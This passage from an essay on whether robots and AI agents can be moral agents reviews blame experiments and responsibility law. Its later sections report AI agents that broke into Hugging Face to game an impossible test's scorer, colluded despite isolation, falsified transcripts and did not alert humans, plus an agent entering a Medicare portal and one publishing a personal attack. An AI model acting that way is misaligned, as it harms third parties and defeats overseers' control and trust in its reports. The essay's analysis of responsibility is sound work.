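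The interpretation of this evidence also depends on one's theory of consciousness. Dehaene and colleagues defend the global workspace theory, which holds that being conscious of something just means that the information becomes available throughout the system. On this theory, the findings about Claude are direct evidence about consciousness, and Dehaene and Naccache call them a landmark. They still urge caution, because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events, and its sense of self differs from ours. Someone who thinks that felt experience is more than the sharing of information will say that the experiments did not test for it.

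Experts are far from agreeing on whether AI systems are or will be conscious. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 39% said the same of future systems. In 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median answers were 1% by the end of that year, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Both surveys predate the experiments described here, so they cannot show whether the results have changed anyone's mind. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no sign that a consensus is coming, and partly for that reason they prefer to base personhood on capacities that do not depend on consciousness.

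## How people judge a robot that does wrong

People often decide whether to blame a robot without knowing anything about its inner workings. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, and take part in a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. Robovie then got the score wrong and denied the student the money. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

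Some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). This goes beyond complaining about a fault, since someone who loses a coin in a vending machine may get angry at it but doesn't think it knowingly deceived her.

Kahn and colleagues relate their result to the hypothesis that people see robots as a new category of being, neither alive nor a mere thing. But the average could also fall between a person and a vending machine if some students judged Robovie much like a person and others much like a machine. The 35% who did not hold it accountable at all may have belonged to the second group. The sample was also only 40 people, so a result of 65% is compatible with a true figure from about 50% to 80%.

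Time magazine pointed out that human operators in another room were controlling Robovie, so it resembled the robot that a human nurse steers remotely. The students who suspected cheating were partly right, because the researchers had arranged for them to lose the prize, but they blamed the robot.

### What the robot knew

Researchers mostly study serious harm by robots with written stories, because they cannot let a real robot hurt people. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, analysed the answers of 513 Americans, recruited online, to a story about a farm. Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. Either a dry season makes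 the pollution severe and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does. About 43 people read each of the twelve versions.

Readers thought the act about equally wrong whether a man, a firm or a robot had done it. In most situations they blamed the robot somewhat less than the others, but blame depended much more on whether the agent, Jarvis, knew than on what kind of agent it was. With the effects of the other factors set aside, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame and the kind of agent for about 4%.

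Readers judged the knowing and the ignorant Jarvis differently, although it spreads the same fertiliser in every version, so they were not judging by outward conduct alone. Nor were they judging mainly by results, because overall they assigned about as much blame when nobody fell ill. Under a threshold of the kind Floridi and Sanders propose, if it measured the pollution, the knowing and the ignorant Jarvis would have been judged alike, but the dry year would have been judged differently from the wet one.

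Stuart and Kneer describe earlier experiments with similar results. Sophie van der Woerdt and Pim Haselager found that people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail from lack of effort than from lack of ability. John Voiklis and colleagues asked people to justify their judgements of humans and robots. People explained why an act was wrong by mentioning its consequences or a rule against it, but explained why the agent deserved blame by mentioning its thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose. So people seem to judge acts and agents separately, much as Mill did, even when the agent is a robot.

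These are close to Courtenage's conditions for responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes similar ones as common to most accounts. But the farm story told readers that the robot could make its own decisions and, in half the versions, that it knew about the pollution. The experiment therefore shows how people judge a robot once they accept that it knows and decides, but not whether they would believe that a real robot does either.

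Stuart and Kneer checked whether readers meant the word "knew" literally. They asked readers to rate four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. Readers speaking metaphorically about the robot should have preferred the statement with quotation marks or the one about information, but those who judged the robot showed no stronger preference for these than those who judged the man or the firm. However, anyone who knows something also has information about it, so a reader could agree with several of the statements at once. Asking readers to pick the single best description would have been a stricter test.

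Their most surprising result was that readers blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want to hold a human responsible, so they play down the robot's guilt. They also warn that if engineers train robots on people's spoken reactions, and people scold a robot less after a disaster than after a lucky escape, the robot could learn to prefer the riskier course.

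The evidence for this effect is thin. It was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when the robot did not know. It also conflicts with a study of car accidents by Joo-Wha Hong, who found that people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver, and that the gap was larger when the harm was greater. People may look for a human culprit more readily on a farm, where somebody must have bought the fertiliser, than in a car with nobody at the wheel, but this is a guess without an experiment that compares the two settings directly.

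### Sacrificing one miner to save four

People also hold robots to slightly different rules. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) used a version of the trolley problem to compare judgements of humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 people in total. Malle and Scheutz reported larger follow-up experiments in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). In the 2016 version, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. Switching the train to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there.

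In the original experiments, people blamed a human more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, and a robot more for leaving it alone. The 2016 research consisted of three experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 participants, and most participants saw drawings of the agent. They set the amount of blame on a slider that ran from none to the most possible. These are the average ratings for the human and for a mechanical-looking robot in the first and third experiments:

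| Experiment | Agent | Blame for intervening | Blame for not intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The figures for the first experiment come from the half of participants who read a neutral description of the choice. When the wording drew attention to the single miner ("direct the train toward the single miner"), the difference between human and robot disappeared. In the third experiment, the agent could save the four by dropping a heavy cart onto the track.

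The larger differences are in the column for intervening, where people were much more lenient towards the robot than the man for sacrificing somebody. They were only a little harder on the robot for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical robot seems more rational and less troubled by guilt or reputation. People may also think that killing one man to save four should weigh on a person, but not expect this of a machine.

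The second experiment, the largest of the three, failed to reproduce the pattern: people blamed the mechanical robot more for intervening than for not intervening, just as they did the human. Malle and Scheutz report this and rightly argue that an effect this small will sometimes fail to appear. But even in the third experiment, the difference in the table was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). It is reasonable to believe that people's rules for robots differ a little from their rules for humans, but the measured size of the difference is not reliable.

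In the first experiment, 35.5% of participants said in their explanations that an artificial agent was not a proper target of blame, while 16.9% objected to calling its act morally wrong. This again fits the distinction between judging acts and judging agents. Such objections also lower the average blame rating, because people who reject the question often set the slider to zero. If a third of participants chose zero and the rest chose 45, the average would be 30. A low average can therefore mean that most people blame the robot mildly, or that many blame it a good deal and the rest think blaming it makes no sense.

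### Whether a human shape changes the verdict

Malle and Scheutz gave some participants the same story with a drawing of a humanoid robot instead of the mechanical one. In the first experiment, these participants blamed the robot about 10 points more for intervening than for standing back, while those who saw the mechanical robot blamed it about 7 points less for intervening. Malle and Scheutz conclude that people treat a robot that looks human more like a human.

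Two results weaken this conclusion. First, although judgments of the mechanical robot differed significantly from judgments of the human and those of the humanoid robot did not, Malle and Scheutz found no significant difference when they compared the two robots directly (p = 0.11). Second, people judged an AI without a robot body much as they judged the human and the humanoid, though they should have treated it as the least human of all if human looks were what mattered. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people have no clear picture of an "AI" and fall back on their usual rules, but say they have no further evidence for this.

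Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, tested a different effect of appearance. The "uncanny valley" is unease about artificial figures that look almost but not quite human. In the first of two experiments, 150 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, read three dilemmas in which somebody had to choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Each dilemma came with a picture of the decision-maker: a man, Honda's robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or "iClooney", a blend of Sonny with a human face. Participants rated how moral the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

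Participants rated the decisions of the robots Sonny and iClooney as less moral than the same decisions by the man or the robot Asimo. In the University of Helsinki's *The appearance of robots affects our perception of the morality of their decisions*, Laakasuo suggests that people find it hard to react to robots like the first two because they cannot tell whether such a robot is an animal, a human or a tool.

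Asimo is also a humanoid, with a head, two arms and two legs. If the result is right, people marked a robot down because its face was too nearly human, not because it had a human shape. This may also explain why Malle and Scheutz found nothing similar, since their humanoid was a simple cartoon that participants liked as much as the mechanical robot. The two studies also measured different things, so a participant could think a creepy robot's decisions are all somewhat worse and still blame it more for acting than for not acting, as people do with a human.

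The evidence from Espoo is not strong either. The experiment had about 19 people in each of its eight versions. The comparison between the two pairs of figures was significant (p = 0.02), but the size of the effect was very uncertain, with the top of the 95% confidence interval more than ten times the bottom. A broader test for any difference among the four figures found none. Appearance probably influences people's verdicts, but these results are not enough to predict whether people would blame a human-looking robot nurse more for a fatal dose than one that looks like a cabinet on wheels.

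Body shape cannot settle whether a robot is a moral agent, so even a small influence of appearance on people's judgements matters. If people judge the same program differently when the robot has Asimo's visor than when it has iClooney's face, at least one of those judgements is influenced by the robot's appearance.

### Letting a machine decide at all

Someone may blame a robot for its decision and still think that nobody should have let it decide. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) examined this second attitude in nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. In the first, about 240 people in the United States and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new model of car, and half that a computer program would. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated having the human decide at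 4.33 and having the program decide at 2.80, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

People were also reluctant to let machines make decisions about parole, surgery and missile strikes. They remained reluctant even when they read that the machine's decision had turned out well, so an expectation of mistakes does not fully explain their reluctance.

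Bigman and Gray explain this partly by the minds that people perceive in machines. Psychologists often divide a perceived mind into agency, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience, the capacity to feel such things as pain and fear. Agency in this sense is narrower than moral agency. People who thought that machines had less of both were less willing to let them decide. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) also uses these two dimensions to explain the difference.

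This explanation rests mainly on a correlation. A woman who distrusts driverless cars because she read about a crash may also say that computers cannot think, without the second opinion causing the first. Bigman and Gray's later studies also give some reason to doubt the explanation. When they made a machine seem more capable of feeling, people did not become more willing to let it decide. People were more accepting of the machine when it only advised a human, or when its greater expertise was made obvious. Perceived feeling may therefore matter less than the correlation suggests, or participants may not have been convinced that the machine could feel.

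People can also refuse to let a machine decide without denying that it is a moral agent. A hospital may forbid a student nurse to give morphine on her own because she lacks training, although nobody doubts that she is a moral agent. Many people might object to a robot deciding for the same reason, and the effect of expertise suggests that some do.

### Blame without belief in a mind

People can blame a robot without thinking it has a full human mind. The students didn't think Robovie had one, though many did attribute mental or emotional qualities to it, and they still blamed it. In Malle and Scheutz's third experiment, participants blamed robots even though they thought the robots had very little capacity for fear, pain or pleasure, and a moderate capacity for memory, thought and self-control.

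People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Jaime Banks in which people attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike. But when Banks asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. The same person may well say that the care robot thought the vial held saline and then deny that it has a mind. She is using belief to explain what the robot did, and she may reserve "mind" for something that feels.

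This suggests that the ordinary concept of blame depends more on the wrongdoer's knowledge and choice than on its capacity to feel, which is closer to Semler's view than to Himma's or Véliz's. Himma could object that moving a slider is not the kind of blame he means. Stuart and Kneer distinguish several philosophical accounts of blame, including giving someone a low moral grade, which can be done without emotion, feeling resentment or indignation, and communicating with the wrongdoer to make her feel sorry. A participant who gives a robot five out of seven for blame may only be grading it. The students who called Robovie a cheat had dealt with it in person and were probably closer to resentment.

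The direction of influence is also uncertain. People may first decide whether a robot has a mind and then whether to blame it, which would explain a correlation between the two. But at least sometimes, people make the moral judgement first, and it changes what they believe about the robot's mind. Aleksandra Swiderska and Dennis Küster found that people saw less of a mind in a robot that acted cruelly than in one that acted kindly. People also see less of a mind in cruel human beings.

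People can also get both judgements wrong. When we predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. For example, we may say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes because its indicator is flashing, which is much quicker than working through its code. Stuart and Kneer think that this useful habit leads people to really believe that the machine has a mind, and then to blame it. Stuart and Kneer treat this as an error because they assume that no machine has a mind yet.

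That assumption was safer in 2021, when few people had used a machine that could hold a conversation about what it had done. A robot that runs on a language model may have some of the functional states that people attribute to it, so a person who says it knew about the danger could be right. But if she said so only because the robot had eyes and spoke politely, she would be right by luck. None of these participants could examine a robot's program, and most were judging a paragraph or a drawing, so their answers are evidence of what they think a blameworthy agent is like, but not of whether any robot is one.

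### Whether blame helps to make a moral agent

Some philosophers would say that whether a robot is a moral agent depends at least partly on how people treat it. A banknote is money because people accept it as payment, and moral agency might be partly like that. If so, a society that blamed robots, accepted their excuses and expected them to make amends would be helping to make them moral agents.

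The usual starting point for this view is P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson argued that we hold people responsible through attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, which are part of ordinary relationships. We resent a friend's broken promise without first proving that she has free will. On one reading of Strawson, at least part of being a responsible agent is having a place in these relationships. Coeckelbergh's proposal to begin from how robots appear to us is similar in spirit, though he grants robots only "virtual" responsibility.

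Children provide the best support for the view. Parents tell a three-year-old that she was unkind to her brother before she fully understands unkindness, and hearing this is part of how she learns what it is. Companies, too, could hardly make promises or owe compensation without laws and customs that treat them as able to, and readers of the farm story blamed the firm nearly as much as the man.

But a robot cannot be a moral agent simply because people hold it accountable. Courts in medieval France tried and hanged pigs for killing children, and this did not make the pigs moral agents. Similarly, 65% of the students held Robovie accountable, but that percentage does not measure how far Robovie was a moral agent.

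A defender can answer that blame has standards. We stop blaming a man when we learn that he was sleepwalking, and the students would presumably have stopped calling Robovie a cheat if they had seen the operators next door. A moral agent would then be anything it is *appropriate* to blame by those standards, which excludes the pigs. But the standards concern what the agent knew, what it could have done and why it acted. Applying them to a robot therefore means asking about its inner states, which still requires evidence from inside the machine.

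It does add the requirement that a moral agent be able to take part in the relationship. Nyholm and his co-authors describe a care robot whose makers say it can look after an elderly woman. It gives her the wrong advice about what to wear for the weather, and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to small print under which it accepts no blame and customers use the robot at their own risk. Nyholm and his co-authors say that robots typically fail to respond to the attitudes we are entitled to have towards a partner in such a relationship, which can make the experience absurd. They see a choice between rethinking responsibility so that it can include machines and limiting the roles we give them.

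A robot with a language model could now answer the family by admitting the mistake, explaining that it had read yesterday's forecast, and promising to check the date in future. This would not count as taking part if the explanation was false or the robot gave the same bad advice the next morning, because the family would have received only the words of an apology. If it checked the date from then on and told the woman when it was unsure, the family would have some reason to go on treating it as answerable, though Véliz would still say that it did not care whether she caught cold.

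The view also seems right that people may have to decide how much understanding a robot needs before it counts as a moral agent, and that they can't find the answer by examining its program. Similarly, nothing in a child's brain marks the day she becomes old enough to blame, and different societies set different ages. But once people had set a threshold for robots, they could still be mistaken about which robots met it.

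## Who is held to account when deployed machines do harm

Unlike the students who blamed the humanoid Robovie, who could not see the people steering it, buyers of the home humanoid NEO know that a person may be steering theirs. The American company 1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. The robot should eventually tidy, fold laundry and put things away on its own, but SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the first owners' robots will do only basic tasks unaided. For anything NEO hasn't learned, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who wears a virtual-reality headset to see through the robot's cameras and move its body. The owner must approve the employee's access, and rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while a person is in control.

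SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that a human operator controlled everything NEO did when *The Wall Street Journal* spent a day testing the robot in 2025. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* calls a robot controlled this way "a very high-tech puppet".

Suppose an operator uses the robot to clear a kitchen table and throws away the owner's box of heart tablets, wrongly thinking it is empty. The intention behind the act is his, so he is the moral agent, as the nurse steering the hospital robot was. 1X may have to answer for him as his employer. Clearing the table was part of the owner's plan too, but throwing away her tablets was not.

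The case is less simple if software helps with the movements. The robot might lose its balance and knock over a kettle while the operator is only trying to reach a cup. Nobody intended that. The coloured lights show that a person is connected but not which movements he commanded, so an investigator would need a log.

The sessions also train the model that runs the robot. Suppose several operators have thrown away boxes with a tablet or two left in them, and months later a robot does the same with no operator connected. Each operator meant to clear a different table. The robot may have a functional intention to clear this one, but no person intended this act.

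### Two intrusions that nobody ordered

Two incidents in 2026 raised the same problem outside the home. Both involved software agents rather than robots. In a software agent, a language model carries out a task by taking actions on computers.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The research organisation METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and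 that about 700 of them joined the attack.

A flaw in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer in their written reasoning, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. By Mill's test, which asks what plan an act belongs to, the agents were cheating in an exam rather than sabotaging a company, but they still broke into Hugging Face's systems.

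METR based this on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Three people could not read all of that in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. The attackers had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, and a model's written reasoning may leave out the real reasons for its actions. Still, much of this reasoning was openly about cheating, which makes it more believable than a flattering explanation would be.

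The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another avoided a step that could have disrupted Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had stolen. A third gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

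In Semler's terms, most of these agents seem to have noticed a moral reason not to attack, but few changed their decision because of it. That does not show that they lacked the ability to do so, because people also go along with colleagues in things they know to be wrong. The one refusal among hundreds is some evidence of this ability, but runs of the same model vary by chance, so it could be luck. Researchers could put the refusing agent's situation to the same model many times, with and without the signs of malice, and count the refusals. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had already restricted access to it.

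The other incident happened in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but became public later. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and saw unpublished statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

### Who apologised, and what happened to the models

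According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the intrusion happened early in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

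On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, "We should have handled our responsibilities better," as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports. He also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Much of his apology concerned the delay. People, not the agent, were entirely responsible for waiting a month and then writing to a public inbox.

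OpenAI (2026) says that it deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack and restricted researchers' access to it. In August the company announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

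These measures closely resemble the censure without blame that Floridi and Sanders proposed for artificial agents, which ranged from monitoring to isolation and deletion. They would make poor punishments because they don't correspond to guilt. The agent that refused to join the attack probably ran on the same model as most of the attackers, so OpenAI isolated it along with them. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part but stayed in public use, where it has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. Both decisions make sense as attempts to reduce risk. A model that has produced hundreds of attackers may well produce more, even if one agent running on it refused to take part.

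### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm, no human seems fully to blame, and the machine itself cannot be blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, the less people can control or intervene in what a computer does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender. It has not malfunctioned, and it had its reasons, perhaps that prisoners would be expensive to guard. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

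- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. The more the system learns and decides for itself, the less its acts express their intentions, and blaming them becomes like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose the target. If its orders do not determine whom it attacks, Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the officer responsible.
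- The machine cannot be responsible, because to hold it responsible we would have to be able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.

Since a just war requires that somebody be answerable for the deaths, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

A responsibility gap differs from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which several people are at fault and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, and three of them eventually died. The causes included software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak investigation of earlier accidents. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. The blame was shared, and nobody could fairly take all of it. Many supposed responsibility gaps may turn out, on investigation,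 to be problems of many hands.

The usual reply to Sparrow is that designers and deployers are still responsible because they chose to release machines whose behaviour they could not predict. An officer who sends out an aircraft knowing that it may bomb prisoners is to blame for risking their lives, even if he did not choose the target.

This reply gets stronger with experience. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released a self-copying program on the early internet and was surprised by how fast it spread. His surprise was perhaps an excuse then, but it would not be one now. OpenAI already had less excuse in July, because its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, according to the company's own account, cited by METR. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several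 signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

The reply does not remove every gap. A company might test a robot thoroughly, warn its buyers and respond to every report, and the robot might still kill someone in a way nobody could have expected. The company would have taken a reasonable risk, as vaccine makers do. It could owe the family money and an explanation without deserving much blame. Whether that leaves a gap in responsibility depends on the machine. If it was only a device that failed, the death was an accident, and we accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Sparrow's case is disturbing because the aircraft seems to have *decided* to kill the prisoners. So the gap is most troubling when a machine comes close to being a moral agent but still can't be blamed.

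Criminal law can also leave a gap in accountability. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but the offender must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". Even if the agent had functional versions of that intention and knowledge, nobody could charge it, because it is not a legal person. The code does allow a court to find a company at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but prosecutors would have to prove this about OpenAI, whatever they could show about the agent. The government has set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone broke the law, and Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls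 for a prosecution.

### Passing the blame to the machine

Joanna Bryson has long opposed proposals such as making the machine a legal person, which might seem to close the accountability gap by creating somebody to sue. According to *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025), she thinks that treating machines as agents shifts blame from designers to the supposed autonomy of the algorithm. She compares AI to a car, which can be very complex without being a moral person.

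Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, warns of "responsibility laundering". It begins with Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a programming library. After he rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent's owner later contacted him anonymously and said that it had acted on its own with little oversight. Because the owner was responsible for that lack of oversight, this explanation is closer to an admission of fault.

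The essay proposes that every agent have a publicly named person who authorises what it may do, can always switch it off, and remains answerable even if it exceeds its permission. This would have helped Shambaugh, who did not know whom to complain to. But in a large company, the named person could be a junior manager who signed a form and had no say in how the model was trained. She would be answerable without having been in control, which is roughly what Sparrow thought unfair to the officer.

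Legal personhood for robots also has a legitimate purpose, which is to compensate victims. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Combined with compulsory insurance, this status might get victims paid quickly. But insurance can pay them without making the robot a person, and holding a robot with no money liable would make it easier for its manufacturer to avoid paying.

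### What the law has decided

In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to the robot Sophia. The announcement did not specify what duties came with citizenship. Citizens can normally be tried for breaking the law, but nothing suggests that anyone expected this to apply to Sophia. The grant is evidence of how the government wanted to present itself, but we can learn almost nothing about the robot from it.

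The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. When judging whether a product is defective, the court must also consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

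If the home robot had learned from its training to throw away tablets, and its owner fell ill as a result, the directive might let her recover money from the manufacturer without showing that anyone had acted deliberately or carelessly. If an operator had been controlling the robot when it threw the tablets away, she would more naturally rely on ordinary negligence law. Neither claim requires a court to decide whether the robot is a moral agent.

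Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance, including Idaho in 2022. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies from recognising it. Idaho's statute lists AI alongside environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient". Legislatures can decide who may own property or appear in court, but declaring a system nonsentient does not determine whether it feels anything.

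Legal personhood and moral agency can each exist without the other. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, though nobody thinks it acts for moral reasons. Before the Civil War, the law in the American South treated enslaved people as property but still punished them for crimes, and they were moral agents throughout. So Idaho's statute denying legal personhood to AI does not show that machines could never be moral agents, and repealing it would not make a machine a moral agent.

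Legal practice shows that societies can compensate victims and restrain dangerous machines without settling whether robots can be moral agents, though this may not always be enough. If a manufacturer argued that its robot had made its own unforeseeable choice, a court might want to know what the robot had represented about the danger and whether its training explained the choice. The answers would help show what the manufacturer could have prevented, even if the robot itself never became a defendant.
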